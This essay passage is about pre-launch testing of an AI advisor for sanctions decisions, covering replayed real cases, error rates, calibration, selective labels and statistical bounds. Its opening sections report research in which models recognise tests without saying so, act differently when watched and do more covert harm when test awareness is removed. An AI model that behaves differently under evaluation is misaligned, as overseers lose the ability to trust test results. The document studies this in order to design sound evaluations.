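An advisor that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each closed-source family, the newest model was the best at distinguishing them.

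A model's awareness of being tested could distort results in either direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences. For the matched cases, the test is more likely to understate shading than to overstate it, because an advisor that believes no real firm is at risk has less reason to protect one. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation, the bias fell on average.

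An advisor can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for such mentions is not enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from real use, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in tests, and the difference remained after the researchers suppressed all detectable talk of testing. Telling the advisor that the case is real doesn't reliably convince it either, because the style of a prompt can reveal a test, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness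 Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that recognition and behaviour can diverge substantially.

A better approach is to build the test from real cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a rate close to that for replayed ones. An agency can do the same with closed files, keeping the live format and instructions and changing only the sentences about the sanction. The replay environment also has to match the real one. Differences between the two were the main reason for Williams and colleagues' largest error, in which they predicted one kind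 of misbehaviour at a twenty-first of its actual rate. An agency whose advisor searches long referrals should therefore replay the search as well.

### The whole pipeline

The agency can also use replayed files to run the complete procedure in the background. The advisor, the code and the reviewers process each case and record what they would have done, while the agency continues to decide cases under the existing procedure.

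Measuring wrongful sanctions requires two rates. In the screening example, the one honest firm among the 40 suppliers scored at 0.975 is 0.01% of all honest suppliers but 2.5% of those debarred. An honest supplier can use the first rate to judge its risk of being debarred, and an official can use the second to judge how far to trust a listing. Neither rate measures missed cases, so a test needs a separate rate for those.

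Overall accuracy doesn't show the balance between these errors. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models that decide whether to flag harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B, which was 54% accurate, flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B, which was 68% accurate, missed 54% of the harmful ones. Some of these failures are easy to fix. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, found that a medical model, asked whether chest X-rays were normal, called every one abnormal, even though its underlying scores separated the two groups well. With a cut-off chosen on separate images, it recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. Testers should record the scores behind the verdicts so that they don't reject a good advisor because of a bad default cut-off.

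Coverage, reviewer load and delay affect one another. If the advisor escalates 60 cases a week and reviewers finish 50, the backlog reaches 260 after half a year, and a new case waits more than five weeks. A two-week trial would barely show the problem. The average wait can look acceptable while a few people wait for months, so the agency should also report the longest waits.

Each of these measures can differ between groups. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models across African languages and measures how many questions a model can answer in each language at the error rate it has in English. An agency could likewise measure what share of each group's cases the advisor can decide at the same rate of wrongful sanctions. If the advisor escalates nearly every file that contains translated documents, the people concerned may suffer no extra wrongful sanctions but will spend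 longer under suspicion.

### A small average error in the wrong place

Developers usually summarise calibration as the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Suppose an advisor rates 10,000 suppliers and is perfectly calibrated on 9,960 of them. It gives the other 40 a 0.975 probability of fraud, but only 24 of those, or 60%, are fraudulent. The gap is 0.375 for these 40 but only 0.0015 averaged over all 10,000, so the advisor appears very well calibrated. But the agency debars only these 40. Debarring them ruins 16 honest firms and does 320 units of harm, while leaving them alone would do 24.

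Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the average error limits the extra loss from taking the probabilities at face value. On their scale the harms of the two errors add up to 1. Here they add up to 21, so the limit is 0.0015 × 21 × 10,000 = 315 units. The actual extra loss is 296 units, close to that limit. An average error that seems negligible can therefore allow a large loss when one kind of mistake does great harm.

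They propose a different measure, cutoff calibration error:

largest value, over all ranges of scores I, of |E[(Y − p̂) × 1(p̂ is in I)]|.

Here p̂ is the stated probability, Y is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and the last factor is 1 for cases in the range and 0 for the rest. Dividing the result by the share of cases in a range gives the largest average gap possible there. In the example, 0.0015 / 0.004 = 0.375, so forecasts for the top 40 suppliers could be badly wrong. A tester can also estimate this measure reliably from a limited sample. The usual average is often harder to estimate reliably because it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes at each exact value, and few suppliers share a score such as 0.9731.

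Hu's results show how misleading the average can be. Of the five models ranked, OLMo had the lowest overall calibration error but the highest miss rate. Llama's error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Calibration can also be worse on rarer cases. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), one model's calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. But miscalibration does not harm the user when the forecast and the true frequency fall on the same side of the decision threshold, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out.

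The tester should therefore look at enough cases just above and just below 0.952. If 39 of 40 suppliers above the threshold are fraudulent, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 87% to 99.9%, so the agency can't be sure that debarring them is right. With 390 out of 400, the lower end is about 95.5%, which is just above the 95.2% threshold.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These checks assume that someone knows the truth about each case, but a sanction often prevents anyone from finding out. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Work by Liu and colleagues on prediction in social systems illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Likewise, once an agency bars a care worker, nobody learns what the worker would have done in the job.

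Suppose an agency considers 1,000 workers and bars 200. Of the 800 it clears, 16 later harm someone. If no one had been barred, the share of all 1,000 who harmed someone could have been anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the barred workers would have done so, to 21.6%, if all of them would have. The records alone can't narrow this range. Assuming that barred workers resemble cleared ones with similar files is risky, because officials may have barred them for reasons the files don't record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore reports ranges instead of single figures. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does the same for some comparisons of accuracy and fairness.

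Retraining on the observed cases can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant for a loan would repay. The model starts by accepting only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total. All of them repay, so retraining raises the rating of that type. The model has only one adjustable weight, so this also lowers the rating of the other 90%, and retraining pushes the weight to its limit. They prove that the resulting model can be as far from the right one as the set of possible models allows, even if applicants never react to it. Their remedy is to assume the worst for rejected applicants, within limits that the lender can justify. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known, but it depends on having sensible limits.

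*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable when the agreement reflects knowledge, but if officials consistently distrust firms from one district, the method would add their prejudice to the data.

### When a harmful forecast looks accurate

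Even complete outcome data can mislead, because a sanction may bring about what the model predicted. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm people and still show good discrimination after deployment, meaning that it usually ranks people who have the outcome above those who don't.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a model predicts shorter survival for them, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that 50% of them live for six months with treatment but only 20% without it. The other patients still receive treatment, and 70% of them live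 that long. Overall six-month survival falls from 60% to 45%. But the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from about 60% to 75%, so the hospital's monitoring would record an improvement.

Account closures based on forecasts of insolvency could distort a bank's monitoring in the same way. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, but that is enough to show that good discrimination does not guarantee safety. A fall in discrimination may even be a good sign if the agency has helped the people at greatest risk.

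Calibration has a similar limitation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if a model's forecasts are calibrated both before and after deployment, then either the model did not change decisions or the changes had no effect on the outcome. An agency that successfully supervises high-risk workers should expect its old forecasts to become too pessimistic.

Estimates of past conduct avoid this problem in principle, but a score can still change what investigators record. If they see a score of 0.96, look harder for guilt and record their finding as fact, the advisor will appear accurate partly because they believed it.

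### Finding out who was innocent

Blind re-investigation deals with that last problem by having a second investigator gather the evidence again without knowing the score or the first result, although the investigator can't recover documents that no longer exist. The agency should re-investigate cleared suppliers as well as sanctioned ones, but random sampling finds few missed cases when fraud is rare. In the screening example, 10 of the 9,712 unflagged suppliers were fraudulent, and a random sample of 200 would have about an 81% chance of containing none of them. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off helps, provided the tester adjusts the totals for the heavier sampling.

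Re-investigating a case after a permanent sanction is too late to help the person concerned. An agency can instead randomly select some cases that are about to end in debarment, pause them and check them fully, so that any firm it finds innocent avoids debarment. If one of 40 pending debarments is wrong, auditing 10 of them has a 25% chance of finding it, so the method protects few firms at first but builds up good evidence over time. An agency that has the resources to audit every pending debarment should do so.

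Closed cases with known outcomes, such as those settled by bank records, are the cheapest to use and put nobody at risk, but they are also the least typical. The evidence that settled them may make them easy, and a model may have read about a famous case in training. The agency should remove any evidence added after the original decision and reserve some cases that the developer has never seen.

None of the three shows what a barred worker would have done. Clearing suspected abusers at random to find out would be indefensible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend randomising which caregivers have access to the model. A barring agency could randomise access by office, keep ordinary safeguards in all of them, and compare the harm to clients and the number of workers barred. This would measure the effect of introducing the advisor without anyone needing to know what each worker would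 have done.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose the agency runs 3,000 verified innocent cases through the whole pipeline and none ends in a sanction. If the true rate of wrongful sanctions is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^3000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives r = 0.000998, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. Each wrongful sanction in the test raises the number needed for the same bound:

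| Wrongful sanctions found | Innocent cases needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A bound of 0.1% may still be too weak. Among the 9,900 honest suppliers in the screening example, it allows about 10 wrongful debarments, which would do about 200 units of harm, compared with 100 from debarring nobody. A flawless result on 3,000 cases therefore doesn't establish that the system is better than debarring nobody. The agency would need about 30,000 innocent cases to rule out more than one wrongful debarment in that pool.

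The test cases must also be independent of one another and representative of real cases. Testing 50 suppliers in 60 versions each gives 3,000 runs, but a clean result then puts the upper bound on the failure rate for new suppliers closer to 6%. If only 150 of the 3,000 cases come from a minority group, a clean result leaves an upper bound of about 2% for that group. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. For an agency, the cases to oversample include those with shared names, missing pages, or innocent suppliers whose paperwork looks damning.

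### Results that should stop a launch

The agency should set its error limits before it sees the results, and run the same tests on the procedure it wants to replace. If the existing procedure is worse, refusing to launch the new system also harms people. If caseworkers now wrongly sanction 0.5% of innocent people, a new system with an upper bound of 0.1% on that error rate is an improvement, as long as it doesn't miss more of the people who are dangerous.

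If the sanction changes the estimate more than neutral text does, no rule should use that estimate. The agency can separate the assessment from the sanction, as suggested earlier, and test again. If the estimate still changes because the forms reveal the sanction, the advisor is unfit for that use. An advisor that escalates everything can safely stay in service only if the reviewers can handle every case.

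A launch should also stop for failures outside the model, such as when reviewers uphold too many wrong estimates given the harm they would cause, or when the backlog keeps growing and late cases end in a sanction by default. A single verified wrongful sanction should stop the launch until the agency understands the cause. If the advisor confused two people with the same name, the agency needs to fix the error and test the advisor on new cases, because passing the old ones would show only that the fix works on cases the developer has seen.

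If the bound is merely too loose, the agency can keep the advisor for less harmful decisions, such as choosing whom to audit, and collect verified cases there. The agency needs to repeat the relevant tests whenever the model version, threshold or document format changes. After launch, someone with the authority to pause the system should watch the results of the random audits. The agency also needs to test the pause, because a rule that debars every supplier whose review misses a deadline would keep debarring suppliers while the advisor was off.
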